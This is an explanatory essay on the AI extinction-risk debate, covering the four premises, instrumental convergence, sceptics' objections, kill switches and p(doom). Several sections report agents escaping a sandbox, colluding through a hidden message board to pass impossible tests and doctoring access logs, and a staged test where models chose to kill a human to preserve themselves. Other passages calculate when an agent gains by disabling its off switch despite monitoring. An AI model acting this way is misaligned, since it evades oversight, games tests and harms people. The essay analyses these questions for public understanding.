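# Public misconceptions about AI risk, and whether outreach to sceptics can avoid damaging the wider debate

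## What is the dispute about AI risk, and who are the sceptics?

The dispute about AI risk is over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and how much anyone should do about it now. Philosophers call a danger of that size an existential risk. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Equally prominent colleagues strongly disagree. People in the field compare their values of p(doom), a person's own probability that AI will bring about extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives a range from 99 per cent for the computer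 scientist Roman Yampolskiy to effectively zero for Yann LeCun, one of three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning.

### The coffee robot

LeCun has been arguing about this for years, and one of the clearest exchanges is an early one. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American. They argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but AI didn't evolve, so it has neither that instinct nor an urge to dominate. The public comment thread that followed survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

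Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied with a toy problem. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the chance of shutdown is *p* and the coffee is worth 1, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. So for any *p* above zero the best policy is to press, even if nobody has programmed the robot with hatred, ambition or a fear of death.

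LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine that objective without safeguards. In the toy problem, a safeguard is a penalty *c* for harming the human. Pressing is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot presses only if *c* is smaller than *p*. Zador doubted the calculation because humans retaliate, so pressing carries its own risk. Russell replied that this was like denying that two and two make four because one of the twos might have been a three.

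Each man was right about the question he had in mind. Russell's calculation does refute the inference from "no survival instinct" to "no danger", but it can't settle LeCun's question, which was whether anyone would build such a robot. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle a machine whose objective is not quite what they wanted. He suspected that 99.9 per cent confidence on that point would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. Alex Turner, who has worked on the mathematics of power-seeking, wrote in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the participants should have been arguing about how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given the objectives a real system might have.

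### The argument, premise by premise

Russell's robot is one piece of a longer argument, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out in steps. It compresses to four premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Their goals may not be the ones their makers intended.
3. For most goals, an agent does better if it acquires resources and avoids shutdown.
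4. People may find such a system very hard to correct or stop.

If all four claims hold, building such systems carries some risk that people permanently lose control, and possibly die out. Someone can accept the whole argument and still think the risk is small.

Superintelligence usually means a system that far outstrips the best humans. Scott Alexander states the first premise plainly in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, some later model will be more intelligent still, and at some point the models will surpass humans. The four premises don't require an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier, but many versions of the argument include one. Such self-improvement would shorten the time available for corrections.

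Alignment, the subject of the second premise, means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat. Advocates cite the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, and which holds that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. They use it to answer the objection that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself that killing people is wrong. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it removes one reason for assuming good goals without giving any reason to expect bad ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in effect resisted it when she told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

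The third premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. The standard examples are self-preservation and resources, to which Swoboda and colleagues add improving one's own abilities and protecting one's goals from change. An agent need not value any of these in itself, since each helps with nearly any goal. A well-known illustration is the "paperclip maximizer", a machine that turns the universe into paperclips without bearing its inhabitants any ill will. The journalist Jesse Singal explains it to newcomers in *Will AI Kill You?*. Sceptics can describe instrumental convergence accurately, as Maarten Boudry does in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* before rejecting it.

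Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports two objections to this premise. Mitchell points out that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start hoarding the world's resources, and asks why we should assume that an intelligent machine would. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo holds that a system can care about survival only if it has something like a body to maintain, and that survival would then come before any task. Di Paolo's objection does not seem to apply to the coffee robot, which presses the button without caring about anything. Mitchell's is harder to dismiss, because Russell's calculation assumes an agent that picks whatever policy scores highest, and whether real systems choose that way is an empirical question.

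The fourth premise depends on the others. A system with reason to avoid shutdown also has reason to resist correction, and it may succeed if it is much better than people at planning and persuasion. Human misuse is a separate route to catastrophe that doesn't depend on any of these premises. For example, somebody could use AI to make a biological weapon, and a person who finds the coffee robot absurd might still worry about that.

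### Which premise do they reject?

Sceptics in this debate doubt that AI poses an existential risk, or that this risk deserves priority, whatever they think of AI's other harms. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) made what he believed was the first taxonomy of their objections, with six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The taxonomy is useful but mixes objections of different quality, from "AI doesn't have a body and so can't hurt us" to the respectable view that progress will be gradual enough to leave time for preparation.

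News coverage simplifies the dispute further, usually into two sides. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) pits Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, against Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Grouping people by the premise they reject or the priority they dispute is more informative.

Some sceptics doubt how capable AI will become. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Gary Marcus wrote in January 2026 that he has "huge doubts" about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and that trustworthy AI will also need explicit, structured knowledge of the world. LeCun has founded a company to pursue a different approach. Both men doubt the current method, but neither says that every method will fail. As of late 2026, AI agents do a large and growing share of professional programming under human supervision. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test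 environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Alexander recalls in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that older objections treated billions of dollars of computing power and a thousandfold increase in scale as magic, and companies have since achieved both.

Others think control will be manageable. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the July agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the fault lay in leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test software. Singal describes the behaviour in nearly the same way: the agents pursued their task single-mindedly and broke the law in the process. But he sees it as a small version of the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI causes a catastrophe by pursuing a harmless goal. The incident doesn't settle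 their disagreement. It is good evidence that a leading laboratory failed to contain its agents, but much weaker evidence about whether a competent one could contain more capable agents.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold views close to this group's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Narayanan expects bottlenecks to spread AI's effects over decades. But he says "We're not AI skeptics" in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, and calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about.

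The wider profession shows the same division. Field surveyed 111 people with research or industry experience in AI and found that their beliefs formed two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. About 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while 51 per cent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

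In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) objects to how the risk is estimated. He starts from a standard breakdown of risk, *R* = *H* × *E* × *V*, where *H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* how vulnerable that thing is. For extinction, *E* is enormous. But the hazard is just "AI", a word he considers far too vague, and the formula can't produce an estimate if one factor is undefined. This objection doesn't refute the four premises, but it calls into question the practice of attaching a percentage to them. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, objects to the evidence instead. In Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian report of BBC interviews, he argues that nothing shows models will inevitably pursue aims that lead to human deaths. An advocate would reply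 that the argument requires only that models may pursue such aims.

People who put present harms first need not reject any premise. Timnit Gebru, a researcher and prominent critic of the AI industry, regards talk of extinction as a diversion. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants attention to focus on misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, attributes the extinction story to the AI industry.

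The remaining sceptics want AI development to go ahead fast, and many of them are in business and politics. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* quotes Huang as calling predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and seeing "zero chance" that AI ends the world by 2030. The second claim covers only the years to 2030, whereas none of the four premises gives a date. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks the concerns are overstated and worries more about concentrated control of AI. President Trump calls the fear of rogue AI a hoax. Singal observes that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose alarm. Benthall makes a similar point about the other side, whose warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Both remarks are reasons to check the arguments carefully, but neither shows that a premise is false.

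### Is it denial?

Yampolskiy borrowed much of his vocabulary from the dispute over climate science. He defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, and wants people to call it out as they would denial in history or medicine. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) go further and classify objections by the type of "mistaken thinking" behind them, which presumes the objections are wrong before any discussion starts.

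The comparison can be challenged, partly on grounds that Yampolskiy himself concedes. He accepts that "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, which are the subject of the existential argument, because the evidence is weaker and the systems do not yet exist to be tested. Field also found no consensus like the one on climate change. Although 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated.

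Better evidence comes from *Why They Disagree* by Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025). They used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, had said about AI up to March 2026. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. Statements of present fact made up 39 per cent of all premises but only 19 per cent of the root disagreements. Forecasts and claims about cause and effect accounted for two-thirds of the root disagreements, and values for about 11 per cent. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a failure.

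That does not look much like a dispute over measurements. But the guests on one podcast don't represent the public, and Koçak and colleagues studied what people said, not why they said it. A speaker with a financial motive could still make an orderly causal argument.

### Misconceptions, disagreements and the people watching

A misconception is a false belief about a settled fact or about what an argument claims, while a disagreement is a reasoned refusal to accept the argument. The 2019 thread contains both, sometimes from the same person. It is a misconception that Russell's worry depends on AI having a built-in lust for power, and the coffee robot example corrects it. The view that designers will include adequate safeguards is a disagreement, which repeating the example won't resolve. Russell had told Vanity Fair that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun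 replied that he understood it and thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, so by then Russell was the one who misunderstood his opponent's position.

Sceptics' own supporters also misread them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who moved towards their view because the model GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood that view.

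It is hard to say how much scepticism rests on misconception. In Field's survey, 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", and the least worried were the least familiar with safety concepts. (The abstract's figure of only 21 per cent who had heard of it does not match the table.) These results do not establish that ignorance causes the doubt, because only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship, and people who worry about a subject tend to read about it. Ignorance of instrumental convergence also cannot explain every sceptic's view, since LeCun knows the concept and is not worried.

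Anyone who answers a critic in public is also addressing onlookers. The critic may well not be persuaded. Turner thought that nobody in the 2019 thread had significantly changed their mind, and Koçak and colleagues cite a project that brought opposing experts together for months with little convergence. But many onlookers have no settled view, and an accurate account of where the two sides disagree can help them even if neither changes its mind. So when Alexander wrote to the psychologist Steven Pinker in October 2026, Pinker's reaction was only one of the effects that mattered. The effect on onlookers can also be bad. Koçak and colleagues fear that a dispute now mostly about forecasts and causes could harden into one about identity and values, which new evidence would do far less to resolve.

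## Which common beliefs about AI risk are mistaken, and which are open disagreements?

Safety researchers have published lists of myths about AI risk for more than a decade, and many of the same beliefs still appear in the press. An early example is the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, which Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2014. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, published a longer list called *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. Such lists can easily attack beliefs that nobody holds, so it matters who has expressed each one. Correcting these beliefs rarely ends the argument, because most of them closely resemble reasonable objections.

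### "It would have to be conscious, or hate us"

Cashmore (2026) argues in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* that people imagine machines rising against humanity because they wrongly attribute human emotions and drives to them. A columnist goes further in TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, arguing that a language model can't decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind to decide with.

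The argument for AI risk doesn't require AI to have feelings or consciousness. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has a goal in the relevant sense because it steers towards a target. AI could also harm people without hating them, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without having anything against ants. Some sceptics understand this. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, retells the ant story correctly, with a construction crew and a skyscraper. Its scepticism rests mainly on the writer having already lived through several predictions of the end of the world.

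Whether advanced systems will pursue broad, lasting goals is still an open question. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) begins her outline of the case for risk with the claim that they will, then looks for weaknesses in that claim first. One might expect goal-directed systems because they are commercially valuable and because training may produce them without anybody intending it. The TechCentral columnist could give up the word "mind" and still doubt that AI will have such goals, though this is harder now that agents do so much professional programming, which requires them to keep working towards something over many steps. But a missile's goal is narrow and ends with the target, and skill at long tasks doesn't prove that a system has any goal that outlasts the task.

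### "The danger needs robots"

In September 2026 President Trump told a technology conference in Los Angeles by phone that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". On social media, he then attacked a scenario of "robots marching". HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax*, which quotes him, points out that robots aren't the main worry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that AI might take control of the internet, or that some group might use it to gain unfair power. The Future of Life Institute argues that a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection, since it could pay people to do the physical work or trick them into it.

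Robot imagery in the AI risk debate did not start with sceptics. The Institute complained years ago about news stories illustrated with armed robots, and all sides still use such pictures. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), which argues against the fear of extinction, appears under an AI-generated picture of a robot staring at knives.

With robots set aside, the harder question is how software would kill eight billion people. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off that month's wave of warnings, conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Researchers at the RAND Corporation tried to work some out in 2025. They judged that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could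 change if armed forces put AI models into the chain of decision. In their scenario for an engineered pathogen, humans still ran the attack. They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting it would face serious constraints.

*Superintelligence is coming soon*, on the website AI Myths, reproduces a more general objection from the AI researcher François Chollet. He argues that problem-solving depends on tools, institutions and surroundings as well as brains, so a cleverer machine would meet obstacles everywhere it tried to act. An advocate can answer that nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger chess player, only the result. That is a fair reply, but it works only if the world is enough like chess, which Chollet denies.

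### "We could switch it off"

About a third of the AI professionals in Field's survey held a version of the belief that we can just unplug AI. Kim Komando, who gives technology advice on more than 500 American radio stations, thought the belief common enough to reject in a headline, *"We'll just unplug it" isn't a plan* (2026).

The standard reply is a small calculation. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if somebody stops it first, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will. If the agent does nothing about that, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it first makes sure that nobody can stop it, its expected score is 1, a gain of 0.1. The reasoning is the same as in Russell's coffee robot example, but without the violence, and again it requires no malice.

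A gain of 0.1 is small, and good monitoring can cancel it. If people notice the interference with probability *d*, and always stop the agent when they notice, interfering is worth 1 − *d*. That exceeds the 0.9 from leaving the switch alone only if *d* is below 0.1. If people catch one attempt in five, for example, interfering is worth only 0.8, so the agent does better to leave the switch alone. But if people are 60 per cent likely to stop an agent that doesn't interfere, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.4, and interfering is better even if people catch half of all attempts. The agent's incentive to interfere therefore grows with the chance that people will want to use the switch.

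Changing the score doesn't remove the difficulty either. If the agent gets *u* for being stopped, the gain from interfering shrinks to 0.1 × (1 − *u*), which reaches zero when *u* is 1. But then the agent scores as much for being stopped as for finishing, so it has no incentive to do the work.

All this assumes that the agent plans ahead, values only the task, and is able to interfere. Critics dispute each assumption. On planning, *AI kill switch* (Indian Express, 2026) reports the security researcher Gary McGraw's view that AI companies mislead people with words such as "escape" and "lie", when any harm results from how humans built and deployed the system. The example works without those words, but it does require a system that compares the outcomes of different actions, and a program that merely continues text in a plausible way might not do that.

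The weakest assumption is probably that the agent values only its task. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) points out that language models have become much more compliant with each generation because developers found problems and patched them. An agent that is also rewarded for obeying may gain nothing by resisting. Advocates accept this but doubt that training will make obedience reliable enough in untested situations.

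Whoever runs an AI agent can normally stop it by cutting off its computing power, as the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most laboratories have ways to shut down their systems, although he thinks lawmakers may need to require them.

The agent incidents of 2026 support some of these assumptions better than others. According to HotHardware's account of the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart set up a hidden message board and worked out together how to pass impossible test tasks. They also tried to break into OpenAI's own network and edited access logs to hide what they had done. So agents have now taken long chains of steps that nobody requested, including steps that made them harder to supervise. But the containment was poor. McGraw called the sandbox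 "very badly engineered", and Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had deliberately disabled guardrails to see what would happen. The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to avoid being shut down. More direct evidence on self-preservation comes from staged tests, such as a hypothetical Anthropic scenario in which several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Such tests can show that a model is capable of that choice, but not how often the situation would arise.

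An off switch might fail even if the AI doesn't resist it. Papernot imagines somebody using AI to spread a computer worm, which people would have to stop everywhere at once, "device by device by device". Cutting the power would also do more harm as hospitals and businesses came to depend more on AI. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the British government rejected a proposed shutdown power in September 2026, saying it "cannot simply turn AI off" because blocking models at home wouldn't prevent their development or misuse abroad. In Washington, members of both parties backed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told CNN that a kill switch won't work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

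The claim "we could switch it off" is therefore roughly true of a company's system running on that company's own machines, but false as a general reassurance. Whether governments and companies can make the claim true of more capable systems is an open question, and partly a political one.

### "A truly intelligent system would see that its goal is silly"

Franzen believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity "will also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence". People make the same assumption about the paperclip maximizer when they argue that something so intelligent would notice that nobody wants that many paperclips.

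A superintelligent system would probably notice what people want, but it could know this without wanting the same thing, as a confidence trickster does with his victims. The American Conservative's writer imagines someone ordering such a system to end war by any means, and the system wiping out humanity. The system could understand that nobody meant this and still carry on, if its goal were to follow the order as worded rather than as intended. This is an example of the orthogonality thesis, and Franzen gives no reason why intelligence alone would make a system want what people want.

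Franzen could have a better reason, though. Present systems learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and may pick up human values from it. Barnett and colleagues make nearly this case. They argue that if a child grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict quite reliably what the child will think of it. If training an AI works like that, a capable system might value humanity because of how it was trained, not because it is intelligent. A commenter who signs as S.K. replied that human drives don't guarantee safety, since people with entirely human drives have committed genocide. Franzen also expects that friendly AIs would help people fight a hostile one. That may be right, but it presupposes that somebody has solved alignment for the friendly ones.

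### "AI safety means censoring chatbots"

AI companies encouraged this belief through the labels they chose. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E, it barred users from making photorealistic faces and presented the rule as a way to minimise risk. People who ran into such refusals came to call them "AI safety", and some mistook the whole field for an effort to police offensive content or protect companies from lawsuits.

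Research on loss of control examines what the model itself would do, whereas a filter can hide an ugly picture without making the model any less able to produce one. But filtering and safety work do overlap. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. One could call that censoring a chatbot, but somebody worried about engineered pandemics would want such requests blocked.

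It is a mistake to equate AI safety with concern about superintelligence, but people disagree about what should count as "safety". In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the focus on superintelligence is "actively counterproductive" to a broader conception of safety, and they want a "big tent" movement instead.

### Which entries on the old lists have aged?

The corrections about consciousness, malice and robots still hold almost unchanged, but the ones about timing are out of date. The Future of Life Institute called it a myth that people who worry about AI think it is only a few years away, and wrote that most of them guessed at least decades. Muehlhauser wrote for the World Economic Forum that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, and wanted research to begin early because it would take decades. By September 2026,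 Coxon was talking about the end of the decade, and Amodei about a possible AI takeover of the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The argument for risk still doesn't depend on a date, but sceptics are now right when they complain that many of the people who worry about AI think it is close.

Safety researchers in the mid-2010s also denied wanting to stop AI research, because existing work was far from anything dangerous. That denial is out of date too, since Amodei has called for slower development at the frontier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have supported the call. Another supposed myth was that only Luddites worry about AI. Sceptics now tend to make the opposite complaint, that the people warning about AI are selling it.

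Sceptics' lists have dated at least as badly. AI Myths treats the idea that superintelligence is approaching as a myth, partly because "we only have narrow AI", meaning tools that do one task and fail when the rules change slightly. That description fits a chess program but not the general-purpose models of 2026. Chollet's point about friction, from the same page, still holds because it doesn't depend on AI being narrow.

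### "Everyone who worries is certain of doom"

The belief that safety researchers expect an AI catastrophe was one of the first they denied, and for most of them the denial is still accurate. The Future of Life Institute compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy because a fire is possible, not because they expect one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, alarmed many people in September 2026 by putting the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. An estimate of about that size can still mean that survival is more likely than extinction.

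The belief is much closer to the truth about Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to S.K.'s chapter-by-chapter summary, they argue that intelligence gave humans their power over the world, and that developers don't understand their models well enough to know why they act as they do. Training reinforces behaviour, so the resulting goals at best resemble what was rewarded, not what the developers hoped for. These goals wouldn't include human flourishing, so a superintelligent system would come into conflict with humanity and win. The book then tells a fictional story of how that might happen, with an AI called Sable, and argues that alignment is far from solved. It ends by calling on countries to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until alignment is solved.

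Yudkowsky and Soares also rely heavily on two other claims. The first is that training will miss its target as unpredictably as evolution did when selection for survival produced humans who like ice cream. They think this makes a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The second is that engineers get only one try, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on systems that could.

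Critics who call the authors certain of doom are only slightly wrong. The authors are nearly certain of it if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, but they wrote the book in the hope that nobody will.

This makes misconceptions hard to correct, because an argument has to be definite before anyone can misunderstand it. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain that there is no definite argument. They wanted to answer critics who accuse them of helping to destroy the world, but found "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They chose the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case, but found that it used parables instead of the premises they had expected.

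Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory can't be falsified. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting, yet Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office. The misbehaviour cited in the book's online appendix, such as blackmail, flattery and antisemitism, seems to them human rather than alien. They also reject the two supporting claims. They argue that evolution could act only on genes, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection directly, so its results should be easier to predict. They also see no sharp line between a harmless system and an unstoppable one. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to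 shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them.

In a line-by-line reply to the essay, S.K. says the argument can be stated in a few phrases, whatever one thinks of the parables. S.K. thinks some model behaviour does look alien, such as one model's unexplained obsession with spirals. S.K. also argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so the absence of attempts is weak evidence about a model that could. Others have pointed out that if an optimistic and a pessimistic theory make the same predictions up to the decisive moment, the optimistic one is just as untestable.

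Barnett and colleagues' criticism seems right about the book but wrong about the field. Grace had published a numbered outline of the case three years earlier, including the holes she saw in it, so the premises were available to critics. Their point about the middle range is serious, and the replies don't refute it. S.K. has to assume either that the problems visible in that range wouldn't be the ones that matter, or that a system would hide the ones that do. But Barnett and colleagues also wrote that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and doctored the logs, which adds to the precedents by their own standard.

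Anyone who objects that a critic has misstated the argument therefore needs to specify whose argument they mean, because the objection may be true of Hubinger's version and false of Yudkowsky's.

### "p(doom) figures are measurements"

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom), a term that began as an inside joke in the late 2000s, with a figure that the London merchant John Graunt worked out in 1662. Graunt used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone with the same records could check his result.

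People who take AI risk seriously often treat p(doom), which began as a joke, as though it were a statistic calculated from records, like John Graunt's mortality figures. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and Ball complains that the presenter was too stunned to ask where it came from. Hubinger had written only that he "personally" thought so. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says that a percentage makes such guesses look "math-based", but it also warns against dismissing the fears.

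Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fullest critique in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and reposted in 2026. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to work from past cases, as insurers do, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a model of how the risk arises. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining a physical model with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants had months to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed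 their minds.

Track records can't settle whom to believe, because rare events hardly affect anyone's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Telling them apart with 95 per cent confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. These totals are so large in large part because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, but that is still far more than any person will ever make.

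In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended putting explicit numbers on the risk because they let people see who predicts AI progress well. Another reader, Aryeh Englander, asked in the comments at AI Snake Oil whether anyone can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can say that the risk is high. He has a point, and it applies to Huang's "zero chance" as much as to anyone's 10 per cent. But a p(doom) still reflects how worried a thoughtful person is, rather than measuring the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to forecasting in general, and only want policymakers to know that no validated method was used to produce these particular figures.

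### "Experts agree that extinction is likely"

According to LBC, Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This describes only what those people think *could* happen, but a hurried reader may well take it as a consensus forecast.

The surveys don't show an expert consensus that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, although many experts take the possibility seriously. Muehlhauser cited a poll in which top-cited AI scientists gave an average probability of 8 per cent to "existential catastrophe" and 40 per cent to an outcome that was "on balance good". The median in a 2022 poll was lower, at 3 per cent, but the question was narrower. Both polls came before the systems of 2026, and opinion may have moved since. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that contributors to MIT Technology Review still disagreed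 that autumn. One saw no realistic route to extinction from present capabilities, while another was more cautious.

People still disagree about who counts as an expert. Muehlhauser conceded that AI scientists are good at building systems but have at best a mixed record of predicting progress. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates run high because people who think AI will change the world are the ones who become AI researchers. Selection could also lower estimates, if people who think AI might kill everyone decline to build it.

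It is much harder to find out how many people hold any of these eight beliefs. The polls that commentators quoted in September 2026 measured how worried people were. Franzen reports that in one poll, 64 per cent of about 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The poll was by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm that critics have accused of asking leading questions. Some of those respondents may have been thinking of an indifferent superintelligence, and others of a robot army or a terrorist with a virus, but the poll would not have distinguished between them.

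## Are warnings of extinction a sales pitch or a distraction from present harms?

Someone can understand instrumental convergence and still think that people who warn of extinction are selling something, or that they take up attention that fraud and deepfakes deserve. Explaining the coffee robot again won't persuade that person. These objections are about the speakers and their effect on other people, so assessing them requires separate evidence.

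### What are the speakers supposed to be selling?

The simplest form of the sales-pitch claim is that the warnings promote AI companies' products. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a technology is. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, calls them "psyops", short for psychological operations. In 2022, Google fired an engineer who believed that a chatbot had become sentient. Stewartson argues that OpenAI and Anthropic then embraced the myth Google had rejected, that there is a hidden being inside the machine.

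AI companies do gain from seeming powerful, especially when they are about to sell shares, but warning of danger would be an odd way to advertise. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the harm they did, and that a company which frightens the public invites regulation. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers told the US financial regulator that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. If the complaint is true, it is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants people to hear how dangerous its work is. If the warnings were advertising, executives would also probably make them more strongly in public than in private. In LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, Coxon says that executives choose sensible phrasing for the press and admit their fear privately, though we have only his word for this.

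The warnings also predate the companies. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Academics such as Russell and Bengio have given such warnings for years, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Like Coxon, Joe Benton left Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he left its safety team in late August 2026 and later wrote that "we may not survive this".

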